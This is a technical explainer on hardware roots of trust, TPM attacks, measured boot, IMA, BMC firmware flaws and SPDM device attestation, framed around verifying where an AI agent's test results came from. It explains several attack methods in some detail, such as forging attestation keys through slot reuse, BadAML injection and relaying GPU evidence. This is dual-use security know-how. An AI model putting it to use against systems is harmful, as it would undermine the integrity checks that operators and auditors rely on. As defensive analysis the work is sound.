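A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, while a firmware TPM accepts the same commands but runs in an isolated part of the main processor. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for silicon roots of trust. Google started OpenTitan with partners, and the non-profit lowRISC now hosts it. Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs, and is meant to be built into processors, graphics chips, network cards and drives. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing variations in the chip.

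| Root | Who makes it | What outsiders can inspect | What it resists | Where it is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | Security-chip makers such as Infineon | The specification, reference code and any certification, but usually not the maker's firmware | Malware; physical probing, if certified | The wiring to the processor; replacement of the chip |
| Firmware TPM | Processor makers such as Intel and AMD | The specification and reference code, but usually not the finished firmware | Malware; probing of a bus outside the processor | Flaws in the processor that isolates it |
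| OpenTitan | Chipmakers using the shared design | The logic design and firmware source, but not the finished silicon | Malware; some physical attacks, depending on the chip | The wiring, if it is a separate chip; the factory |
| Caliptra | Chipmakers that build it into their own products | The same as for OpenTitan | Malware, even with control of all changeable code on the chip, for its most valuable secrets | Attacks that open the chip; the factory |
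| PUF | The maker of the chip that contains it | Published circuit designs, in some cases | Theft of a stored key, since it stores none | Noise, ageing and signals that leak from the circuit |

The choice between a separate chip and an integrated one depends mostly on who has physical access. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with reasonable skill can bypass a separate root by inserting a device into its wiring, and that a root inside the processor is much harder to defeat this way. This favours integration when the cloud operator might be an attacker. However, a firmware TPM shares a processor with much other code, and a certified discrete chip has defences against physical attack that a general-purpose processor may lack.

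An open design lets outsiders search for bugs and back doors in the logic, which they can't do with most TPMs. But the Caliptra specification leaves the physical layout, manufacturing process and certification to each chipmaker. It covers attacks that suddenly change a chip's voltage or measure its power use, but strongly recommends countermeasures without requiring them. Two chips with the same open-source logic could therefore differ a lot in how well they resist laboratory attacks.

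*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) reviews PUFs for small connected devices. The most common type uses ordinary memory cells, each of which tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, whenever the power comes on, because its transistors are slightly mismatched. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and even the manufacturer can't reproduce it precisely. Temperature, voltage and age can flip some of the bits, so the chip needs error correction before it can use the pattern as a key. According to the review, PUFs are promising for large fleets of cheap devices. A PUF replaces only the fused secret, so the chip still needs trustworthy code to take the first measurement, and the manufacturer still has to certify a public key.

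### Attacks on TPMs

The older attacks targeted particular chips or the wires around them. A discrete TPM traditionally sends an unsealed secret to the processor over a few exposed wires. In 2019, the security researcher Denis Andzakovic attached cheap equipment to those wires and read the key that decrypts a Windows disk. TPM 2.0 can encrypt this traffic, but only if the software requests it. The Trusted Computing Group now publishes guidance on protecting the connection from eavesdropping and interference.

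In TPM-Fail, also from 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues recovered private keys without probes, using small differences in how long TPMs took to produce signatures. The attack worked on Intel's firmware TPM and a certified STMicroelectronics chip, and both companies issued fixes. In faulTPM, published in 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor and extracted the secrets that protect its firmware TPM. The attack took a few hours of physical access and worked on Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The flaw is harder to fix than a software bug because the fault occurs in the silicon.

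More recent problems come from the Trusted Computing Group's reference implementation, code that many TPMs share. Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* describes two memory errors from 2023 that affected hardware TPMs and every virtualisation product Quarkslab tested. Another flaw, CVE-2025-2884, became public in June 2025. The function that signs with a shared-secret method did not check that the method suited the key, so a malformed command could make the TPM read beyond the intended data. The CERT Coordination Center warned that this might expose sensitive data. Neowin's *AMD Ryzen 9000, 8000, 7000 CPUs have a vulnerable TPM-Pluton* reports that AMD released a firmware fix. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) lists no known exploitation, but that assessment dates from the week of publication.

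A flaw made public on 11 August 2026 is the most damaging to provenance so far because it defeats credential activation. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the reference code keeps loaded keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same memory slots. An attacker loads a key from outside into the first slot, removes it and starts a hash calculation there. The TPM does not erase the slot, so the outside key's name remains. When the attacker runs the credential-activation command on that slot, the TPM takes the name to belong to a key it holds and releases the secret. The certificate authority then certifies a false attestation key, which the attacker can use to sign quotes with invented measurements.

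This attack, CVE-2026-6726, requires elevated privileges on the machine. That requirement is less reassuring here than for many security flaws, because a TPM in a provenance chain is there partly to produce evidence that an administrator can't forge. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes a companion flaw, CVE-2026-6727, in which the time a TPM takes to decrypt certain messages may let an attacker decrypt data meant for the endorsement key. That data includes credential-activation challenges, so under some conditions this flaw could also lead to forged quotes.

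AMD and Intel confirmed that both flaws affect them, and AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* identifies its firmware TPMs as affected. Of the 37 vendors on the CERT Coordination Center's list, 31 were still listed as "unknown" a day after publication, including Infineon, Nuvoton and most large cloud providers. That status leaves open whether a vendor is vulnerable, and several vendors had already released updates. The developers of libtpms, a software TPM, said they had already fixed CVE-2026-6726 with an earlier patch for a flaw with a 2021 identifier. A fix for essentially the same mistake had therefore been public for years while the reference code still contained it.

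A certificate authority can protect itself before every TPM has an update. Instead of credential activation, the Trusted Computing Group recommends a protocol in which the TPM signs a description of the new key and the authority checks two name fields that are identical only if the key came from outside. An authority that must keep using credential activation can encrypt the challenge under a new label that only repaired TPMs accept. Neither method automatically rechecks old certificates, so an auditor who relies on an attestation certificate from before August 2026 can't rule out that it belongs to a forged key unless the authority has tested the key again.

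### What the manufacturer has to get right

OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, a specification for open-source firmware that runs on a hardware root, assumes that the chip's boot ROM has no vulnerabilities, that nobody can extract the secrets in its fuses, that its random numbers are unpredictable, and that its hardware keeps unauthorised software away from the keys. A buyer can read test reports and certificates about these properties but can't confirm them by querying the chip, since a chip with predictable random numbers, for example, would still pass every signature check.

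The buyer also has to believe that no copy of the secret exists. In one factory procedure that Google allows, equipment outside the chip generates the device secret, writes it to the hardware and destroys the original. The Trusted Computing Group notes that some manufacturers may also generate endorsement keys outside the TPM, because generating them inside is too slow for a production line. Anyone who keeps a copy can sign as the chip from anywhere, and the certificates will look the same. Generating the secret inside the chip avoids this risk.

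Even then, the manufacturer could certify the wrong key. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker on the production line who replaces a chip's certificate request with their own and receives a genuine certificate for a key that was never in the chip. The factory could also fail to program a chip's secret. In Google's profile, such a chip uses all zeros as its secret, which anyone can guess, so the factory has to test that zeros do not reproduce the chip's keys.

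The manufacturer's choice of cryptography is also hard to undo. Google's profile recommends an elliptic-curve signature scheme. Caliptra 2.1 puts both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature on each certificate, so a verifier that checks both is safe as long as either scheme remains secure. However, the discoveries of 2026 cast some doubt on both schemes.

Caliptra lets owners depend less on the factory. After delivery, an owner can burn up to two 16-byte random values into spare fuses, and the chip derives a new identity from these values and the original secret. A thief who copied the factory secret earlier can't compute the new identity but could use the stolen secret to vouch for a false one, so the owner has to register the new identity over a connection the thief can't intercept. In a rented server the owner is the cloud operator, so this protects the operator from the supply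 chain but doesn't protect the package's maintainer from the operator.

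## Measured boot

A signed TPM report is only as reliable as its measurements, which measured boot supplies. As a machine starts, each stage hashes the next one into a platform configuration register (PCR) before running it. In the package example, these hashes could reveal an altered kernel on the server that runs the tests.

### The extend rule

Software adds a measurement to a PCR with an operation called extend. If *m* is the new measurement and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the TPM computes

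PCR_new = H(PCR_old || *m*)

where || means joining the two values end to end. The result replaces the old value, so one 32-byte register can cover any number of measurements.

A simplified, insecure version of the register update is new = (10 × old + *m*) mod 97, where *m* is the hash of the next component and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes 3, 5 and 7. Starting from 0, the register goes to 3, then 35, then 66. If someone alters the boot loader so that its hash is 6, the register goes to 3, then 36, then 76. The final value also depends on the order of the hashes, since 5, 3, 7 gives 52.

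The altered boot loader can't erase its own measurement, because the firmware sent that measurement, 6, to the TPM before the boot loader ran. Software can't set a PCR directly, so the boot loader could only extend the PCR again to try to reach the approved value. This is easy with the toy rule, where extending 76 with 82 gives 66. With SHA-256, the attacker would need about 2^256 attempts to find a measurement that produces the approved value.

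An attacker might instead try to clear the register and send the approved hashes from the beginning. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) therefore requires that PCRs 0 to 15 reset only when the whole machine does, because a full reset sends the processor back to the measuring code. If the early firmware fails to initialise the TPM, later code might initialise it and record false measurements, so the firmware has to block access to the TPM, reboot the machine or disable it.

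An altered boot loader can record a false measurement of the kernel it starts next, so a verifier that finds an unknown boot loader can't rely on any later measurement.

### From reset to operating system

On a typical Linux server with UEFI, the standard firmware interface on modern machines, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The processor and the TPM reset together. The processor starts in the root of trust for measurement.
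2. This code records its own version, hashes the rest of the motherboard's firmware into PCR 0 and starts it.
3. The firmware measures its settings into PCR 1, the code on add-in cards into PCR 2, and the secure boot policy into PCR 7.
4. The firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed value called a separator. It then hashes the boot loader into PCR 4 and starts it.
5. The boot loader measures the kernel and starts it. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes how GRUB, a common boot loader, records its own commands and the kernel's command line in PCR 8. GRUB also hashes every file it reads, including the kernel, into PCR 9.

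The separator marks where the firmware's control ended. The firmware can seal a secret to the value a PCR holds just before the separator, and the operating system can never unseal it because the separator changes that value. Some firmware omits the separator, so systemd, the program that starts most Linux services, adds its own.

At each step, the measuring code also adds an entry to an event log in ordinary memory with the PCR number, the hash and some information about the component. Because the TPM is slow, the main processor does most of the hashing. If the firmware can't measure one of its own components, it must extend PCRs 0 to 7 with an error value so that their values don't match those of a normal start-up.

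### Replaying the event log

A PCR value alone doesn't show which component changed. The verifier therefore asks for the event log along with the PCR values, which the TPM signs in a quote. The verifier then replays the log, starting from 0 and applying the extend rule to each entry in turn.

In the toy example, an accurate log of the altered start-up lists 3, 6 and 7, and the replay gives 76, which matches the quote. The log is in ordinary memory, so malware can replace the 6 with the approved 5, but the replay then gives 66 while the TPM still reports 76. If the malware deletes the entry instead, the replay gives 37, which doesn't match either.

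A match shows that the log contains the measurements the TPM received, in the same order. The verifier still has to compare each hash with its reference value, the hash it expects from an approved component. It should identify each component by its hash, not by a label such as "GRUB version 2.06", because an attacker may be able to edit the label without changing the hash.

An incomplete log fails the replay even on a machine that hasn't been compromised. For example, firmware can take further measurements after the operating system has fetched the log. UEFI firmware records these in a second table, which the verifier also needs.

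### Secure boot and measured boot

Measured boot records a bad component but still runs it, while secure boot refuses to run it. In secure boot, the firmware stores a list of public keys it accepts and a list of keys and hashes it rejects, and checks the boot loader against both. The boot loader then checks the kernel in a similar way.

Secure boot decides locally what may run, so by itself it gives a remote auditor no evidence. It also accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old kernel with a known vulnerability, unless someone has added that kernel to the reject list. Measured boot records which kernel ran, so a verifier can reject an outdated one. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, points out that measured boot can also catch malicious drivers that carry a valid signature.

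A measurement has no effect until somebody acts on it. Wisehart suggests sealing the disk key to approved PCR values and having the organisation's certificate authority refuse certificates to machines with the wrong measurements. An altered machine might still start, but it couldn't read its data or connect to the rest of the network.

It makes sense to use secure boot and measured boot together. Secure boot stops most unapproved code from running, and measured boot gives an outsider evidence of what ran. That evidence includes whether secure boot was on, because the firmware records secure boot's state and keys in PCR 7. PCR 7 is one of the easier registers to check because it usually stays the same when a new kernel is signed with the same key.

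### Measuring files with IMA

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues the measurements after start-up. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, when a program opens or runs a file, the kernel checks the file against a list of policy rules. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the contents, adds an entry to IMA's own log and extends PCR 10. It normally skips a file whose hash is already in the log.

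The log's first entry is the boot aggregate, a hash of PCRs 0 to 9 that ties the log to the preceding boot. Gedela and Yaswanth describe it as covering only PCRs 0 to 7, which would leave out the kernel that GRUB measures into PCR 9.

The verifier replays the IMA log the same way as the boot log, but the IMA log can be much longer. Gedela and Yaswanth tested their game-integrity system with about 8,000 entries, which they consider realistic for a desktop after a few hours. A first check took 15 seconds on average, including 12.2 seconds to read the log and build a tree of hashes from it. Caching the hashes of old entries cut that step to 0.18 seconds. The server rejected all 100 logs they had truncated and all 100 with duplicate entries.

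IMA's policy determines what it measures. A built-in policy described on SourceForge covers programs that run, files that a program maps into memory as code, and files that the administrator account (root) opens for reading. This could miss most of an AI agent. Suppose the coding agent's runtime is a Python script that an ordinary account passes to the Python interpreter. IMA would measure the interpreter but not the script, because the interpreter reads the script as data. IMA would also skip the model's weights, which are data too, unless root opened the file. The operator can fix this by adding a rule, such as one that covers all files belonging to a particular account.

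IMA can also deny access to a file that lacks a valid signature or the expected hash. This feature, called appraisal, is the equivalent of secure boot for files, and it needs neither a TPM nor an outside verifier.

### Hashing a model file

If the GPU server loads a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the kernel has to read all 140 GB to compute the short hash that the TPM receives. SHA-256 processes the data in about 2.2 billion blocks of 64 bytes. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so several processor cores can't share the work of hashing a single file. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, the runtime would wait 140 seconds before it could use the weights.

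Splitting the weights into 28 files of 5 GB would let 28 cores work at once and finish in about 5 seconds, if storage could deliver 28 GB per second. The verifier would then need 28 reference values instead of one.

Another option is fs-verity, a Linux feature that typically hashes a file in blocks of 4 KB, then hashes those hashes in groups, and so on up to a single root hash. For the 140 GB file, this means about 34 million blocks and 1.1 GB of stored hashes. Someone has to build this tree in advance, after which the file is read-only. The kernel can then check each block when reading it from the disk. The Linux kernel documentation lists a policy option that makes IMA use the fs-verity hash instead of its usual hash, so IMA doesn't have to read all 140 GB first. If the file has no fs-verity hash, IMA logs a violation, which the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes as an entry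 of all zeros.

IMA logs the same kind of violation if one program has a file open for writing while another has it open for reading, because the contents could change during or after the measurement. Both methods cover only the file on disk, so IMA doesn't check the weights again once the runtime has copied them into its own memory or onto a GPU.

### Ordinary changes and reference values

PCR values also change for innocent reasons. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists many of the routine causes on Linux.

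| PCR | Contents | Ordinary causes of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motherboard firmware | A firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware settings and boot order, typically with serial numbers | A new processor or memory module; a different boot order |
| 2 and 3 | Code and settings for add-in cards | A new card |
| 4 | Boot loader | A boot loader update |
| 5 | Boot loader settings and the disk's partition table | A new or resized partition |
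| 7 | Secure boot state and keys | A certificate update; a longer reject list |
| 8 and 9 | GRUB's commands and the files it reads | A new kernel; a different kernel option |
| 10 | Files that IMA measures | Running new programs, or the same ones in a different order |

According to ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide*, PCR 1 most often changes because the boot order has changed, frequently after someone plugs in or removes a bootable device. A bootable USB stick left in the machine by mistake can therefore trigger the same alert as an attacker who changes the firmware settings.

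Checking log entries is more manageable than checking final PCR values. Suppose a company's servers use three firmware versions, four boot loaders and five kernels in any combination. If all three components were measured into one register, that register would have 60 acceptable values, but the servers' logs would contain only 12 different hashes in total.

This doesn't work for sealing, because the TPM checks only the PCRs, not the log. The Trusted Computing Group says that attestation alone would need only a few PCRs, and that it grouped measurements into separate registers mainly to make sealing practical. For instance, an owner who seals a disk key to PCR 0 can install a new kernel without losing access.

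The owner can also avoid resealing by configuring the TPM to accept any PCR values signed with a particular key. Before a firmware update, the owner calculates the new values and signs them. Systemd supports this by measuring the kernel and its accompanying files into PCR 11 as a single package, so the owner can predict the value. But anyone who steals the signing key can approve altered software, so the key needs protection too.

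Someone also has to supply the reference values. A manufacturer can publish a reference integrity manifest, a signed list of the measurements to expect from each firmware version. But ZEDEDA warns that not all manufacturers follow the specification strictly, and that it can be hard to find out why PCR 1 changed without the logs from before and after. Wisehart calls measuring every step on every machine in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking", partly because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware and kernels.

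The Trusted Computing Group describes a simpler method for firmware settings. An administrator configures a machine, records the measurements and treats them as the known good state. This detects later changes, but if an attacker had already altered the settings, the known good state will include those alterations.

A machine that hasn't been tampered with can still fail the check if it uses kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel without going back through the firmware. The PCRs don't reset, so the verifier needs the IMA logs from both kernels. The old kernel copies its log when it loads the new kernel, so the copy misses any measurements made between the load and the switch. If any were made, the replayed log won't match PCR 10.

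### Vulnerable code and changes in memory

An approved hash identifies a piece of code but doesn't show that it is safe. A kernel's hash stays the same after someone finds a serious bug in it. The verifier then has to withdraw the reference value, though it may have to keep accepting the old kernel until the operator has patched every server.

An attacker who exploits such a bug can change the running kernel or the agent's runtime without changing a measured file. Gedela and Yaswanth tried six attacks on a demonstration game. Their system blocked the four that didn't alter live memory, such as replacing the program file, within 15.3 seconds. It missed the two that did, one that used a debugger to write into the running game and one that placed code in memory without loading it from a file. They had predicted both failures, because IMA measures files when a program loads them and doesn't monitor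 memory afterwards.

Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in trusted execution environments, where the processor shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Attestation at launch doesn't detect later memory corruption. They propose also attesting every write to the program's memory that comes from external input.

A restart clears changes that exist only in memory, and malware that altered the boot files to survive the restart would show up in the new measurements. But a server can run for months between restarts. If the testing server last started in March and published its quote in June, the boot measurements describe the software it loaded in March.

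### BadAML and inputs that escape measurement

The Trusted Computing Group's specification leaves some gaps in what gets measured. A driver on an add-in card can load further code that the firmware hasn't measured, and the specification relies on the driver to measure it. The specification recommends, but does not require, measuring some of the firmware on separate processors, such as the baseboard management controller. An owner can switch off some optional measurements in PCR 1, but the firmware must record which ones are off.

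Another gap involves the tables that firmware uses to describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. These tables follow the ACPI standard and can contain small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the kernel runs to configure devices and which can read and write memory. On ordinary PCs, the specification requires a measurement of the ACPI data stored in the firmware before the firmware modifies it, so this measurement doesn't cover the modifications.

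*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious cloud operator could use AML to take over a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the operator out. In the set-ups tested, the operator's software supplied the ACPI tables through an interface that the launch measurements didn't cover. The virtual machine's kernel then ran the AML in those tables with access to private memory, so the operator could insert code into the kernel while every measurement still matched its reference value. The attack worked on both Linux and Windows, and it doesn't depend on a particular make of processor.

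GitLab's advisory *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes BadAML as a generic vulnerability in confidential-computing set-ups that use ACPI. Contrast, a confidential-computing product, fixed the problem in version 1.18.0. Corgea's copy of the advisory adds that Contrast was vulnerable on machines with AMD's SEV-SNP but not Intel's TDX, where the measurements included the ACPI tables. TDX has its own measurement registers, and slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, show that they use the same extend rule as a TPM.

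Measuring the tables exposes a change but doesn't show whether the new AML is harmless. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, and how. They propose a sandbox that stops AML from accessing encrypted memory. Legitimate AML didn't need this access in any of the 18 configurations they tested, which came from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The sandbox made each memory access by AML 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but AML made few accesses, most of them during start-up.

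Foing's *ACPI*, a patch submitted to the Linux kernel in 2026, would add a similar restriction, denying access whenever it can't determine whether the memory is private. Because this check would be part of the kernel, an auditor could confirm its presence from the kernel's hash without judging the operator's tables.

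## The baseboard management controller and other processors in the server

PCRs describe the software that a server's main processor ran. A server contains several other processors with their own firmware, and some of them can interfere with the main one. The most powerful is usually the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, operating system and network connection. Greenbone notes that the BMC works even when the server is switched off or unresponsive.

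A data centre can't send a technician to every crashed machine, so the BMC has extensive powers. According to SecurityWeek, it can monitor the server, update its firmware and install an operating system. A typical BMC can also switch the power on and off, send keystrokes through a virtual keyboard, and present a disk image from the network as if it were a USB drive. On many motherboards it can rewrite the flash chip that stores the host's firmware, which helps when a server no longer starts.

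An attacker who takes over the BMC gets the same powers. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* says the BMC operates below the operating system, so security software on the host can't detect or block what it does. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 AI servers have BMCs, warns that these controllers often run outside an organisation's usual security monitoring and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

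### What the host's PCRs reveal

If an attacker controlled the BMC of the server that runs the tests in the package example, the host's PCRs would reveal some of the possible attacks but not others.

| Action by the BMC | Trace in the host's PCRs |
|---|---|
| Restarts the server | The PCRs start again from their initial values, and a reset counter in the TPM's next quote goes up |
| Changes the boot order | Usually a new value in PCR 1 |
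| Starts the server from a virtual disk | New values in PCRs 4, 5, 8 and 9, depending on what the disk contains |
| Rewrites the host's firmware | A new value in PCR 0, if the code that takes the first measurement is out of the BMC's reach |
| Types commands into the running system | None, unless the kernel's file measurements in PCR 10 cover the programs the commands start |
| Changes the host's memory while it runs | None |
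| Runs altered BMC firmware | None, unless the platform measures that firmware |

Whether the BMC can tamper with firmware measurement depends on where the first measuring code is stored. The BMC can't change code in mask ROM, but it can replace code stored in the same flash chip as the rest of the firmware. If the motherboard's wiring also lets the BMC reset a separate TPM chip without resetting the rest of the machine, the BMC could get around the rule that PCRs 0 to 15 reset only with the whole machine.

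Changes to memory are harder to detect. Many BMCs connect to the main processor over PCI Express, a bus that lets devices read and write the host's memory directly. The processor's IOMMU, which restricts the addresses each device can reach, should prevent abuse. If it is off or misconfigured, a compromised BMC may be able to overwrite the agent's runtime after start-up. The runtime could then report that all 212 tests passed when it had run none, and the machine's quote would still match every reference value.

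### A BMC that checks the host

The BMC starts before the host, so a manufacturer can also use it as an anchor. HPE's servers, for example, have a controller chip with its own silicon root of trust. In a design of this type, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The server gets standby power, and code in the BMC chip's ROM checks the signature on the BMC's firmware.
2. The BMC starts while the main processor stays in reset.
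3. The BMC reads the host's firmware from flash and checks it.
4. If the firmware passes, the BMC releases the main processor from reset. If not, it restores a good copy or keeps the server off.

Some manufacturers give this job to a separate security chip, which could use an open design such as OpenTitan. The chip checks the BMC's firmware as well as the host's, so the BMC doesn't have to verify its own.

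Checking firmware at start-up doesn't protect the BMC from later attacks through its network interface. The check also happens inside the server, so a remote auditor learns nothing from it unless a protected key signs the result. Even a BMC that checks the host is privileged and therefore needs attestation itself. Its main firmware should not be able to read the key that signs the attestation or choose the measurements.

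### The AMI flaw

CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software, is a serious example of a bug in approved firmware. An attacker could use it to bypass the BMC's login remotely. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, disclosed it in March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

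SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC technology is in millions of devices from makers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, although Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attack could disable servers until someone re-provisions them. It also lists seven earlier MegaRAC flaws, including a set of default credentials that gave full control of the BMC.

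AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, but server makers then had to issue their own updates. On 25 June, the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited and set a deadline of 16 July for action, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Cyber Security News says it was reportedly the first BMC flaw in that catalogue.

A signature check would have accepted the vulnerable firmware, just as it would accept an outdated but signed kernel. A verifier with measurements of the BMC could have rejected versions older than AMI's fixes, 12.7 and 13.5. Neither check would have detected an attacker who had changed only the BMC's memory.

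### The Supermicro flaws

Supermicro's problems were in the code that decides which BMC firmware to accept. In January 2025 the company patched CVE-2024-10237, which could let an attacker install malicious firmware. Ivanov (2025), a researcher at the security company Binarly, describes how Binarly bypassed the fix, a flaw now tracked as CVE-2025-7937. A similar flaw in other Supermicro products is tracked as CVE-2025-6198. It could also let an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust, the feature that should have stopped unapproved firmware from starting.

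The fix for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete too. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a successor vulnerability that would give an attacker complete control of the BMC and access to the host's operating system. The malicious firmware would also survive a BMC restart. Ivanov (2026) published *Have you patched?* in January and hoped it would be the last part of the series. An auditor should ask for the exact firmware version, since a server could have the September 2025 patch and still be vulnerable.

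The Hacker News (2025) lists medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two 2025 flaws. These scores probably understate the danger for provenance. In Binarly's scenario, an attacker tricks an administrator into installing the malicious firmware, but a dishonest cloud operator is the administrator and could install it directly. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had found no exploitation of that flaw as of September 2025 but rated its potential technical impact as total.

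In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to commercial BMC firmware, that let attackers bypass authentication and gain privileges. A week later, NVIDIA announced 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which is software that automates server fleet management rather than a BMC. *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports that the worst was a built-in credential, with a severity score of 9.8, and that version 2.0 fixes all 14.

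### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, apply to the host's firmware, BMCs, network cards, GPUs and other devices with their own firmware. They cover critical settings as well as code, and group their recommendations under protection, detection and recovery.

Protection means that firmware can change only through an update mechanism that verifies the source of the update and cannot be bypassed. The Supermicro flaws were failures of protection.

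Detection means finding corrupted firmware or settings, ideally before the device uses them. It requires a root of trust outside the firmware being checked. Cloudborne, an attack that Eclypsium discovered in 2019, shows what can happen without reliable detection. According to Eclypsium, an attacker could plant malicious code in a server's BMC, and the code remained there after the cloud provider gave the server to another customer. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it. In the package example, somebody who rented the testing server a month before the maintainer could have tampered with its BMC.

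Recovery means restoring the firmware and settings from a copy known to be good. The copy has to be out of reach of an attacker who has corrupted the main copy, or a server could stay unusable indefinitely, as in the worst case for the AMI flaw. It should also be recent, because an old copy could bring back a bug the owner had already patched.

NIST calls a device resilient if it can prevent unauthorised changes, detect damage and repair it. A device that only prevents unauthorised changes is protected, and one that can detect and repair damage but may not prevent it is recoverable.

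Recovery can make an auditor's job harder. If the testing server had corrupted firmware when version 2.4.1 came out and repaired itself a week later, a quote taken after six weeks would show no sign of the corruption. The auditor needs a quote from the day of the tests and a protected log of any repairs. SP 800-193 is mainly about keeping machines working, so a server can follow it without giving outsiders any signed evidence.

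### How SPDM attests a device

Devices can provide that evidence through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. The requester is the party that asks for evidence, and the responder is the device that gives it. For a GPU, the exchange goes as follows:

1. *Negotiation.* The requester and the GPU agree on a protocol version, their capabilities and the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
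2. *Certificates.* The GPU has up to eight slots for certificate chains, so the manufacturer and the owner can each provide one. The requester fetches a chain, or uses a stored copy if the GPU reports a matching hash, and checks it up to a root certificate it accepts.
3. *Challenge.* The requester sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The GPU signs it together with a hash of the earlier messages. A valid signature shows that the responder has the private key for the certificate. It also reveals whether someone altered the negotiation, for example to force a weaker algorithm.
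4. *Measurements.* The requester sends another nonce and asks for some or all of the GPU's measurements. These can include hashes of its firmware and settings, its debug state and its security version number. The GPU signs them with the nonce.
5. *Appraisal.* A verifier compares the measurements with reference values and checks that the security version is recent enough.

OpenPRoT's sequence goes directly from the certificates to the measurements, without a separate step to prove that the device holds the key. Omitting that step makes little difference, because a signature over fresh measurements also proves this.

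A BMC and a network card can go through the same exchange, but the verifier is looking for different things.

| Device | Important measurements | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Boot loader, operating system, management settings, debug state | Restart the host, replace its firmware or start it from another disk |
| Network card | Firmware, settings and, on cards that run one, the operating system | Alter traffic or, if protections are off, the host's memory |
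| GPU | Firmware, debug state, operating mode | Change the model's weights or its answers |

SPDM carries measurements but doesn't guarantee they are true. Like the BMC, a network card or GPU needs a root of trust, such as a built-in Caliptra block, that keeps the measurements and the signing key out of the control of the device's main firmware.

OpenPRoT's firmware can act as a responder, reporting on itself to an outside party, or as a requester, checking network cards, storage controllers and accelerators such as GPUs. It can evaluate these devices' evidence without a network connection, which suits isolated sites. Devices that use a manufacturer's own evidence format need a plug-in, which adds code to a component everyone has to trust.

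A strict policy can be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that AI supercomputers have almost no spare capacity, so widespread attestation failures could leave a whole machine idle, and that one wrong result could lead operators to reject hardware worth millions. This gives operators a reason to ignore failures until they are confident that nearly all of them reflect real problems. But the group also says that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody acts on them.

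### Joining device evidence to the host's

An auditor investigating version 2.4.1 needs to know that the approved GPU was in the server that ran the model. Separate certificates for the server and the GPU don't show this.

The host's firmware can make the connection at start-up. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 firmware specification lets it query a device through SPDM, then extend PCR 2 with the device's firmware measurements and PCR 3 with its settings. The host's ordinary quote and event log then cover the device as well. However, this evidence dates from the last restart and is only as trustworthy as the firmware that collected it.

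A verifier can get fresher evidence by sending a nonce *n* to the server. Let *m* be the GPU's measurements, *k₁* the GPU's key, *k₂* the TPM's attestation key and H a hash function. In simplified form, the server returns:

*E₁* = Sign(*k₁*, *n*, *m*)

*E₂* = Sign(*k₂*, PCR values, H(*n*, *E₁*))

The verifier checks both signatures and recomputes the hash. If someone replaces *E₁* with evidence from another GPU after the TPM has signed, the hash no longer matches. But the TPM accepts any value in that last field, so an administrator could forward the nonce to a clean GPU in another building, get a valid *E₁* from it, and give the TPM the hash of that evidence.

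An encrypted session makes this trick much less useful. Software covered by the host's quote sets up the session with the GPU, which signs the key exchange with its certified key. The software then sends the model and its inputs only through that session. A distant GPU could still answer, but it would have to do the actual work, because the GPU in the server couldn't decrypt the data. The Trusted Computing Group reports that new accelerators support SPDM connections that end inside a confidential virtual machine, so the host's operating system can't read the traffic.

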